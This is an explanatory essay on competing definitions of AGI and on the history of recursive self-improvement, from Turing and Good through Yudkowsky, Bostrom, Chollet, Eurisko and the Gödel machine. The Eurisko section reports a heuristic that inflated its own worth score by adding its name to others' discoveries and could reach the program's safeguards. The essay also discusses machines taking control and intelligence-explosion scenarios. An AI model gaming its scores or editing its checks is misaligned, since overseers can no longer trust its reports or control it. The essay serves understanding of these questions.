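OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by economic work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Todd quotes this definition in *Do we already have AGI?* and takes it to mean that for almost any job you would rather hire the AI than a person. Workers and investors care about this kind of work, but what counts as valuable changes with the economy. If machines do a job very cheaply, that job may soon make up a smaller share of spending.

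*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and others at Google DeepMind, proposed separate scales for breadth and performance. A system could be narrow or general, and its performance could be emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso or superhuman. "Competent" meant at least as good as the median skilled adult, "expert" meant at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and "virtuoso" at least the 99th. The paper rated the chatbots of the time as emerging AGI, and Todd reports that its 2025 update still rated no system as competent AGI.

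*From AGI to ASI* uses "AGI" for the competent level, but drops the word "skilled" and describes it as the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. This change matters a great deal for tasks like drafting a contract or reading an X-ray, which the median human cannot do.

A third approach adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, for a maximum of 100. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on how people's scores on different tests correlate.

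| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled, but three of the ten abilities did not improve. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities. They also accept that other weights would be reasonable. Both models would get zero if the overall score were their lowest ability score instead of the sum.

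*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a method for judging claims about AGI, rates this definition highly on breadth. Psychologists had settled the ten abilities in advance, so a developer cannot pass by picking the tests that suit its system. However, the definition does not make clear whether a system qualifies if it shows these abilities only when prompted.

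A theory of human abilities may not fit language models. People with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics, so it makes sense to test the two separately in people. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that abilities are not so cleanly separated in language models. If he is right, the ten categories may divide a model's abilities in the wrong places, although the scores would still show which human tasks it can do.

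Legg now divides AGI into stages. In an interview summarized in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he described "minimal AGI" as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" would cover the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. To pass his test for minimal AGI, a system must first complete a large set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to the system must then search for months without finding a weak point. This search guards against developers preparing a system for a known list of tasks.

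Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, objects to a similar definition from Legg, under which an AGI would outdo the typical person on "virtually all cognitive tasks that humans can typically do". In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus says this "dramatically moves the goal posts" compared with how the two had discussed the term a year before. He is complaining that a researcher made the test easier before any machine had passed it, whereas in the AI effect critics make the test harder after a machine has passed it.

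Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, reserves "AGI" for human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala's 2026 article *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Very few humans would pass his "Einstein Test", which is whether a system that knew only what physicists knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

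Forecasts are hard to compare for the same reason. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. Reporting this as "AGI by 2028" would place his forecast for full AGI several years too early. Hassabis's forecast of two to three years uses the more demanding meaning, so it implies much faster progress than Legg's, even though the dates are similar.

### One model, several verdicts

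OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company said Astra could lay out a circuit board, build a 3D city scene and fill in a draft tax return, and that it had helped to improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers, a combination of tasks that few people could do.

Astra meets at least one published definition of AGI. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester concludes that Astra has reached the first stage of AGI, which Forrester had defined thirteen months earlier as systems that are effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. This is a low bar, and other people might call such a system narrow.

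Astra almost certainly fails the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. They give scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but Forrester's own description of Astra allows a rough estimate. Forrester says that what Astra learns during a task "dies with the run", and that today's models do not adapt to a user's preferences over months. Hendrycks and colleagues test this kind of learning under long-term memory storage, which is worth 10 points. Without those points Astra could score at most 90, and AGI requires 100. A product that saves notes and reads them back later might earn some of the 10 points.

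It probably fails OpenAI's charter definition too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists OpenAI's own results for the model, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark but only 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Benchmark scores don't measure how many jobs a system can do, but these don't look like the results of something that outperforms people at most paid work.

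The results on ARC-AGI-3 are the hardest to interpret. In this test, a system enters an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Whether the model itself nearly solved the test therefore depends on whether that software counts as part of the model.

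ARC-AGI-3 mainly measures how efficiently a system learns. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize explains that it counts actions to see how much experience of an environment a system needs. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of levels. Despite its name, the test was never meant to settle whether a system is AGI, and ARC Prize cautions that even a perfect score would not prove it.

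### Whether AGI already exists

At the briefing before Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people to later date the creation of AGI to about this time. *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, in Information Age, quotes him as adding that "it might be about this model". Days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived".

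The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, observes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Both also had a commercial interest in the claim. Revell (2026) notes in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more on the way. The model was only days old, so neither statement followed anything like Legg's months of searching for weak points.

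Agüera y Arcas makes a more careful case. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He treats generality and level of ability as independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. He says "we got AGI when we started to have language", because predicting the next word well, though a single task, requires knowledge of almost everything people write about.

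On the other side, Goertzel told Musser in September 2026 that he had been using Astra and that it only did faster what he could do himself. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to the amount of text and computing power that current models need. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less and would still learn and reason better. Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 only partly answers this objection, because the action count leaves out everything the model learned in training. A version of *From AGI to ASI* that cites mathematical proofs AI systems found in the autumn of 2026 still describes current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough".

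Todd had argued against the claim earlier in the year, when people were making it about Claude Code and GPT-5.3. His main point was that the models were better than any human at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost all humans at others. They could not organize a contractor to decorate a bathroom, finish a Pokémon game that children can finish, or run a vending machine while someone tried to cheat them. Some of these examples are probably out of date. Todd also answers the argument that the models are already intelligent enough and only need the right software around them. He thinks some of the gaps are in the models themselves, and that AGI doesn't exist until someone has built the necessary software.

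Much of this disagreement is about words. Agüera y Arcas could accept everything on Todd's list, and Todd agrees that current models are "impressively general". They differ over whether a general system must also reach a human level to count as AGI. Agüera y Arcas's usage is closer to the contrast with "narrow AI" that the term's inventors wanted. Todd insists on the human level because a system with gaps remains a tool that makes people more productive, while one that can do almost everything a person can is more like an addition to the workforce. Such a system might cause explosive economic growth or leave humans without power. He worries that if people call today's systems AGI and find that life goes on as usual, they will stop taking warnings about AGI seriously.

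Goertzel's and Bach's objections concern what the systems cannot do as well as what to call them, so experiments could support or refute them. It also matters whether people are talking about one system or several. Soon after Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra helped to formalize and check it. The proof is evidence about what OpenAI can build, but finding it should not count as one of Astra's abilities.

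### Replacements for the term

When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and noted that no contract still depended on it. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reads this as an admission that "AGI" has become a marketing term. Goertzel, Legg and Voss had needed the term because "AI" no longer referred to the field's original aim. Within about twenty years, "AGI" had become just as hard to define.

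In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote "powerful AI" instead of "AGI", which he thought was imprecise and carried too much science-fiction baggage. His term is vaguer, but he described it more specifically, as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in so many copies that it would amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

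Other proposals replace breadth with something easier to observe. Holden Karnofsky's "transformative AI" is AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. It could be quite narrow, for example brilliant at science and little else, but one can only be sure that it qualifies after the change has happened. Leopold Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker" is a system that employers could hire for almost any job done from home. Todd would prefer people to say what they mean each time, but he admits that none of the alternatives is as catchy as "AGI". Even "AGI" is less familiar than people in the field think. He reports that only about 10% of the public, and 70% of attendees at the largest AI conference, seemed to know what it stands for.

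Companies have increasingly moved to the term "superintelligence". Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI towards superintelligence, and Meta set up its Superintelligence Labs that summer. The term is older, and Hendrycks and colleagues take their definition from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

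*From AGI to ASI* sets a much higher bar, requiring a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they can't build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

The meaning of "AGI" is already becoming less precise too. Agüera y Arcas finds that many people now use the term to mean superintelligence, and the White House uses "super intelligence" for all AI.

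Some of the newer terms describe AI by its ability to do AI research. The AI Futures group, which forecasts AI progress, uses "automated coder" for a system that could replace all the software engineers on a leading AI project, and "superhuman AI researcher" for one that could fully automate the research. Hendrycks and colleagues define "recursive AI" as a system that can carry out the whole process of AI research and development without human input, and so create markedly more advanced systems. They list it separately from AGI because it could arrive earlier or later. It might arrive earlier, for example, if a system excelled at designing and training models but still could not do an ordinary task such as organizing the decoration of a bathroom.

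## From Good's intelligence explosion to the term recursive self-improvement

The idea that a machine could help make a better machine is older than the name "artificial intelligence". The phrase "recursive self-improvement" appeared about fifty years after that name, and the writer who popularized it was thinking of a particular kind of program.

### Before the term

In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing suggested that researchers write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it, instead of trying to program an adult mind. Their first child machine would probably not be good, so they would have to teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness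 can often think of a change that would correct it. People do the redesigning in this scheme, but elsewhere in the paper Turing wrote that a machine might help to write its own programs, or predict the effects of changes to its own structure. He called these "possibilities of the near future".

Turing went further in a 1951 lecture. He thought that machines, once they had begun to think, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. His reasons were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, neither of which requires one machine to design another. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the lecture in a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI.

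The mathematician John von Neumann, who began to study self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s, came closer to the later idea. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his view that there is a critical level of complexity. Machines below that level can build only machines simpler than themselves, but above it the process "can become explosive", with each machine building others more complex and capable than itself. But von Neumann had no precise definition of complexity, and his subject was reproduction rather than intelligence.

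The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 was much more modest, and its item on self-improvement is only three sentences long. McCarthy and his co-authors wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, that people had already proposed some schemes for this, and that the question could also be studied abstractly. They did not say what the machine would improve, how fast, or whether one improvement would help with the next. They also treated self-improvement as something an intelligent machine would do, not as a way to build one.

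### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, turned the idea into an argument. Muehlhauser finds a version of it in a 1959 paper by Good, but the famous version is a few sentences in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out steps 4 and 5 below, which Good left implicit.

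1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass any person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
4. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it could therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. The same is true of that better machine, and of every machine after it.
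6. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Steps 3 and 4 follow from the earlier steps. Step 5 also requires that a more intelligent machine be a better designer, which is plausible. But step 6 does not follow from step 5, because each machine might be able to design a better one while the improvements became so small that they never added up to much.

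Chalmers gives an example in which a 10% increase in intelligence leads to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Suppose the starting machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence. The table compares gains that stay the same size with gains that halve each time.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
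| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 20 | 672.7 | 121.4 |

When each gain is half the previous one, every machine still designs a better one than itself, so step 5 remains true throughout. But the scores level off about 21% above where they started.

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people, so human intelligence is already "left far behind" when the first one exists, even if it never designs anything. This definition makes it easy to miss that the intelligence explosion is a separate claim about what happens afterwards.

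Good's machines also differ from the self-rewriting programs that later writers imagined. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century. Ultraintelligent machines would then design all later ones as new machines, without needing to change their own code. Good did not try to guess what principles those designs would follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers, like many others who quote Good, omits this condition.

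### The missing premise

Chalmers fills the gap with what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If this is true, a machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer can produce a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and the gains don't shrink with each generation. Chalmers considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one for an opponent to attack.

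The thesis has to hold only from the human level up to superintelligence, and only for some type of system that people can build. Chalmers uses the example of a superintelligence 100 times as intelligent as a person. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, it would take 49 generations to reach that level from the human level.

It could still fail in several ways. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or the gains may diminish, as in the table. A more intelligent system may also be no better at designing AI, just as a brilliant historian may be no better than others at designing engines.

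Whether there seems to be an explosion also depends on how one measures intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, which counts each tenfold increase as one more unit, the scores in the "every gain is 10%" column rise by the same small amount in every generation, so growth looks steady. Chalmers responds that the measure has to agree reasonably well with what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. He also shows that the argument works without the concept of intelligence, as long as some ability helps a system make other systems with more of that ability. Programming might be such an ability, and getting better at it could then bring other abilities with it. He thinks this is more plausible for scientific ability than for the ability to be happy.

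Whether the thesis is true therefore depends on the particular abilities and systems involved. In 2010 there was little evidence either way, because AI systems did hardly any AI research.

### The singularity

Meanwhile, "singularity" had become a more popular term than "intelligence explosion". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced it in a 1983 opinion article and made it widely known with a 1993 essay, in which he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge noted that, according to a recollection the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published in 1958, von Neumann had already spoken of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history.

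In a passage that Cunningham quotes, Vinge describes the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded". The word thus describes a limit on what people can predict, not the process that leads there, so someone could believe in a singularity caused by brain implants rather than by machines that design machines. For Zhang and colleagues, the singularity is the supposed end state, the intelligence explosion is the process that leads to it, and recursive self-improvement is the mechanism that drives the process.

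Chalmers found people using "singularity" in looser and stricter ways, from any unpredictable result of rapid technological change to a point where speed and intelligence become infinite. The infinite version comes from an argument about speed, which Ray Solomonoff, one of the participants in the Dartmouth summer, set out in 1985. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of research. Once AI systems do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

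2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

An infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers points out that the laws of physics rule this out, although they may allow speeds far beyond those of the human brain. A more practical objection is that the sum includes only thinking time, and a faster researcher still has to wait for someone to build the chip factory.

The argument about speed is independent of Good's argument about intelligence, since machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse. Yudkowsky's 1996 article, which he later marked as obsolete, predicted a singularity by 2021.

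### Seed AI

Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In June 2001 the institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length text on how to make a very powerful AI benevolent. Its glossary defines a "seed AI" as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". The main text mostly uses "recursive self-enhancement" instead.

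*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives the fullest explanation of recursive self-improvement. It was not printed until 2007, when it appeared as a chapter of *Artificial General Intelligence*, a book whose title Goertzel, Legg and Voss had chosen. The draft of the chapter still calls the book *Real AI*. The published book therefore contained both "artificial general intelligence", which people now use for the field's original aim, and "recursive self-improvement", which they now use for a way to reach it.

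In the chapter, Yudkowsky distinguishes the thing that makes improvements from the material it improves. In human culture, people are the improvers and knowledge is the material. Knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, so culture grows faster and faster, but the brains that produce it stay much the same. He calls this a "weakly self-improving" process. In a "strongly self-improving" process, the improvements also make the improver more intelligent. He thought full self-improvement of this kind had no analogue in any known process, including biological evolution.

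If the spam filter described earlier retrains every night on newly sorted messages, it gets better at recognizing spam, but its method of learning stays the same. To improve recursively, it would have to find a better method of learning and then use that method to find the next improvement.

A system can even work on its own code without improving recursively. An optimizing compiler translates programs into instructions for the processor and makes the programs run faster. It could compile its own code to produce a faster compiler. But running the new compiler on the same code again would gain little or nothing, because it uses the same fixed set of optimizations. Yudkowsky puts optimizing compilers at the bottom of a series of stages of self-improvement. Further up, an AI finds many small improvements to itself, but only the programmers' changes make new kinds of improvement possible. At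 the top, the AI's own changes also make new kinds of improvement possible.

He separately ranked how much of the work the AI does. At one middle stage, the AI may have taken over a significant part of the programmers' work, but nearly all the progress still depends on the programmers' creativity. The share of the work an AI does is therefore a poor measure of how much it drives progress.

Yudkowsky also warned that recursive self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI". Someone first had to build a system with a fair amount of general intelligence, and for a long time the human programmers would contribute much more than the system. Popular versions of the idea left out this warning. *Seed AI*, on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, describes a program that probably starts with minimal intelligence and rewrites its own source code, without human intervention, until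 it reaches or exceeds the human level. In the chapter, Yudkowsky had written that one cannot rely on this kind of growth from an unintelligent core.

An entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, makes a different mistake. It correctly defines recursive self-improvement as improving one's ability to make improvements, but then states that each step will yield exponentially more improvement than the last. Good's argument has the same gap. Each generation of a system could be better at improving itself, but if the difficulty of finding further improvements grew faster than that ability, each step would yield less.

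### Who used the phrase first

Cunningham's collection of definitions gives Yudkowsky's 2007 chapter as the source of "recursive self-improvement", but the phrase already appears in the 2001 glossary. It may be slightly older, because the glossary refers readers to another of Yudkowsky's 2001 texts, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, for the full definition of "seed AI". The glossary doesn't explain "recursive self-improvement", which suggests that Yudkowsky expected at least some readers to know or guess what it meant.

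There is a small chance that the wording of the text changed when the institute later re-typeset it under its new name. Yudkowsky may also not have been the first to use the phrase, since it combines three ordinary English words. Zhang and colleagues say more cautiously that he "codified" the concept in 2001 and 2007. The phrase thus probably dates from 2001 or earlier. Yudkowsky is its most likely source, and he certainly did the most to spread it.

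### One system or a whole economy

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in a long series of blog posts about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these posts, including Yudkowsky's "Recursive Self-Improvement".

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improved versions to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

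Hanson then described a similar attempt. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. His team built such tools, used them in its own work, and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Despite this head start, the team had not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, by the time Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and its members dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason to expect a small team of AIs, or a single AI, to be an exception.

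Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the winner of a competition gets ahead. The lead is smaller if competitors can copy each other's ideas, share technical standards, or need supplies from each other. Today's form of life seems to have eliminated every other form, whereas farming and industry spread with much less inequality between winners and losers. Hanson attributed the smaller inequality mainly to information leaking more easily, which he thought was a good sign for the future.

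Yudkowsky agreed with all of these factors and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and the advantage that earlier successes give explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He titled a later post "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". By the standard of his earlier chapter, the mouse and hypertext were only weakly self-improving, because they gave engineers better tools but left the engineers' brains as they were. A self-improving AI would also improve the engineer, which is the AI itself.

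He also thought that such a process was very unlikely to produce moderate growth and that "it should either flatline or blow up", unless the returns diminished at exactly the right rate. This claim is too strong as it stands. If each generation of AI is 10% better than the last and takes a year to build, ability doubles about every seven years, which is moderate growth. Yudkowsky could answer that better AI would also need less time to build its successor, but Good's argument does not establish this.

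In an article from the same year, which Cunningham quotes, Hanson wrote that machine intelligence could cut the time the world economy takes to double from about 15 years to between a week and a month, although the Alignment Forum entry describes his view as a slow and gradual accumulation of improvements. Both men thought progress could speed up enormously. They disagreed about whether one system would get far ahead of everyone else or whether the gains would be spread over an economy in which many firms sell to, copy and learn from each other.

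Neither of them had a good test case. Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about a machine that can redesign its own mind, and it is hard to separate from his loss of funding. Yudkowsky had no historical example of his own, since by his own account nothing like a seed AI had ever existed.

### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the phrase to a much larger audience with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He described an early AI that designs an improved version of itself, which designs a better one in turn, and wrote that this "recursive self-improvement" might continue long enough to cause an intelligence explosion. To discuss how fast it would go, he used a simple ratio:

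rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, whether it comes from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so it is high when a lot of effort achieves little. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system's own effort becomes the main source of its improvement. The numbers in this table are invented.

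| Situation | People's effort | System's effort | Recalcitrance | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crossover | 10 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| After it, no harder to improve | 10 | 90 | 4 | 25 |
| After it, much harder to improve | 10 | 90 | 50 | 2 |

In the last case, the system does 90% of the work, but progress is still slower than before because the easy improvements have already been made. So an AI could take over nearly all of AI research without causing an intelligence explosion.

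Bostrom thought a takeoff, if one happened, would probably be explosive. One of his reasons was that recalcitrance might be low at the critical time, for example if a single missing insight had been holding a project back. The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance doesn't itself support this expectation, because unless someone can measure recalcitrance independently, they can only infer it afterwards from how much the effort achieved. But the ratio does clarify what people disagree about. Someone who thinks recalcitrance will rise faster than optimization power should expect progress to slow, however capable the AI becomes.

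*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad argues that this claim relies on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, partly because good ideas tend to become harder to find as a field advances, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives enough reason to accept those assumptions. Even if Thorstad is right, a slower or smaller effect could still be important.

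### Chollet's objection

In November 2017 François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, published an essay called *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. (He later created the first of the ARC tests, a series that includes ARC-AGI-3.) He objected to the idea that intelligence is a property of a brain or program that could be increased without changing anything else. In his view, what a mind can do also depends on its body, its surroundings and above all its culture. He argued that a person who grew up without language, books or tools would achieve very little, however good their brain was, and that nobody designs an AI alone, because the designer relies on what a civilization has learned.

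Chollet added that recursively self-improving systems already exist and don't explode. His main example is science, where discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries. The number of scientists and the resources they use have grown exponentially, but he judged that scientific progress had been roughly linear. Later discoveries are harder to make, and researchers in a larger field spend more of their time keeping up with each other.

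Yudkowsky replied the following month. He argued that a system does not always need a civilization's accumulated knowledge, and pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started from the rules of Go, played against itself, and within days was better than any human player, although people had studied the game for thousands of years. He also thought the history of science was the wrong comparison, since it shows what people can do with more and more knowledge but nearly unchanged brains. This is the distinction he had made in 2002 between weak and strong self-improvement.

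The reply makes a good case that Chollet's examples do not rule out an explosion, but a weaker case that one is likely. AlphaGo Zero became much better at Go, but its method of learning stayed the same, so it did not improve recursively. It also had an ideal evaluator (whatever decides that a changed system is better), because the rules of Go determine who has won and a computer can play a huge number of games. By contrast, finding out whether a new way of training a large model is better may take weeks and cost a lot in computing power. Chollet's point about bottlenecks applies to that kind of research even if a machine does it. His claim about linear progress is harder to assess, since it depends on how one measures scientific progress.

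### What later users dropped

In these early writings, "recursive self-improvement" usually meant one program rapidly improving itself by rewriting its own source code. Yudkowsky's default scenario in 2001 was a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and reaches extremely advanced technology about as fast as physical limits allow. He advised designers to prepare for a rise to superintelligence within "weeks or hours", and he also thought a very fast rise was the most likely outcome.

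The focus on source code made sense when people expected an AI to be a program that programmers could read and edit. The Alignment Forum entry lists neural networks among the designs that would find it harder than a seed AI to improve themselves. But most of a large language model's abilities come from its parameters, and its human-written source code is short by comparison. In April 2023 a LessWrong user asked whether recursive self-improvement was still relevant to deep learning.

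Researchers who continued to use the term applied it to other parts of a system. Zhang and colleagues sort recent work by whether the system changes its instructions, its stored memories and skills, its parameters, or the software around the model. They find that almost all of this work improves a system's performance but not its underlying ability to improve. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, questions the word "self", asking whether a program is still the same "self" after it has replaced most of its code. He suggests "Recursive Source-code Improvement" as an alternative, which avoids the philosophical question but would exclude a language model that improves by changing its parameters.

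Writers also dropped the assumption of a single program. Holden Karnofsky's 2021 description of AI that automates scientific progress, which Cunningham includes in the collection, covers both single systems and groups of systems. In 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic used recursive self-improvement in a "prosaic" sense to mean a compounding increase in the productivity of whole AI laboratories, including the people who work there.

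The association with speed has lasted longer, but mostly as a prediction. Many people still expect recursive self-improvement to be fast, while some of the 2026 definitions require only that an AI system can design and develop its own successor. In this respect, those definitions are closer to Good's 1965 argument, in which each machine designs another, than to the seed AI that Yudkowsky used the phrase to describe.

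## Programs that change themselves, and what each one improves

Programs that change parts of themselves are older than the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and researchers have built many more since language models learned to write code. These programs differ in what they change. One may revise its stored rules, another may edit its own source code, and a third may speed up other software that is useful for building AI. They also differ in what evaluates the changes, which may be a proof, a test, another model or a person. An improvement is recursive only if it makes the next improvement easier, and not every change that makes a system better at its task does this.

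### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat began developing Eurisko in 1976 at Carnegie Mellon University and continued at Stanford from 1978. His earlier program, the Automated Mathematician, generated mathematical concepts by modifying short programs, and used hundreds of heuristics to decide which concepts to extend. The heuristics never changed. They suited the simple concepts the program started with, but worked less well on the more advanced ones it built.

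In Eurisko, heuristics could also work on other heuristics. Eurisko stored each one as a record with separate entries for its conditions, its actions, its past results and a number for its worth. A round went roughly like this:

1. Eurisko took the most promising task from a list, such as exploring a design or examining a heuristic.
2. It applied the heuristics that fitted the task. One of them recommended making narrower versions of any heuristic that usually failed but was occasionally very useful.
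3. It tried out the new heuristics and raised or lowered their worth according to the results.
4. Heuristics with a high worth got more use in later rounds, including on other heuristics.

Eurisko's best-known success was in *Trillion Credit Squadron*, a game in which players design fleets of starships on a budget of a trillion credits. It compared designs by simulating battles. Eurisko's fleet won the American championship in 1981, and a new fleet won in 1982 after the organizers had changed the rules. Lenat regularly reviewed the results and removed heuristics he thought were bad, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit.

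One heuristic that Eurisko created rose almost to the maximum worth. Lenat eventually found that it had done so by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery. Such behavior was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguards. Lenat finally set aside a small core of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

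Eurisko stalled because it depended on people for most of its knowledge. A small change to a complicated rule usually produces nonsense unless the rule is written in a language that suits the subject, and Lenat had to supply both the language and the basic facts for each new subject. He decided that the lack of general knowledge was the main obstacle, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Eurisko altered its own means of improvement, but its record consists mostly of individual successes, so it is hard to tell whether later improvements came more easily than earlier ones.

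### The Gödel machine

A program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful would not have Eurisko's problem with misleading scores. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described such a program as a theoretical design. It begins with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms, which are statements the searcher may take for granted. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, the rewards and costs of actions, and whatever the designers know about the environment. The machine's goal is to maximize its expected utility:

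u = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) ]

Here r is the reward at each time step, T is the end of the machine's life, and E is the expected value given the current state of the machine and its environment. The machine then works as follows:

1. The proof searcher generates a possible rewrite of the machine's code.
2. It looks for a proof that making this rewrite now gives a higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is.
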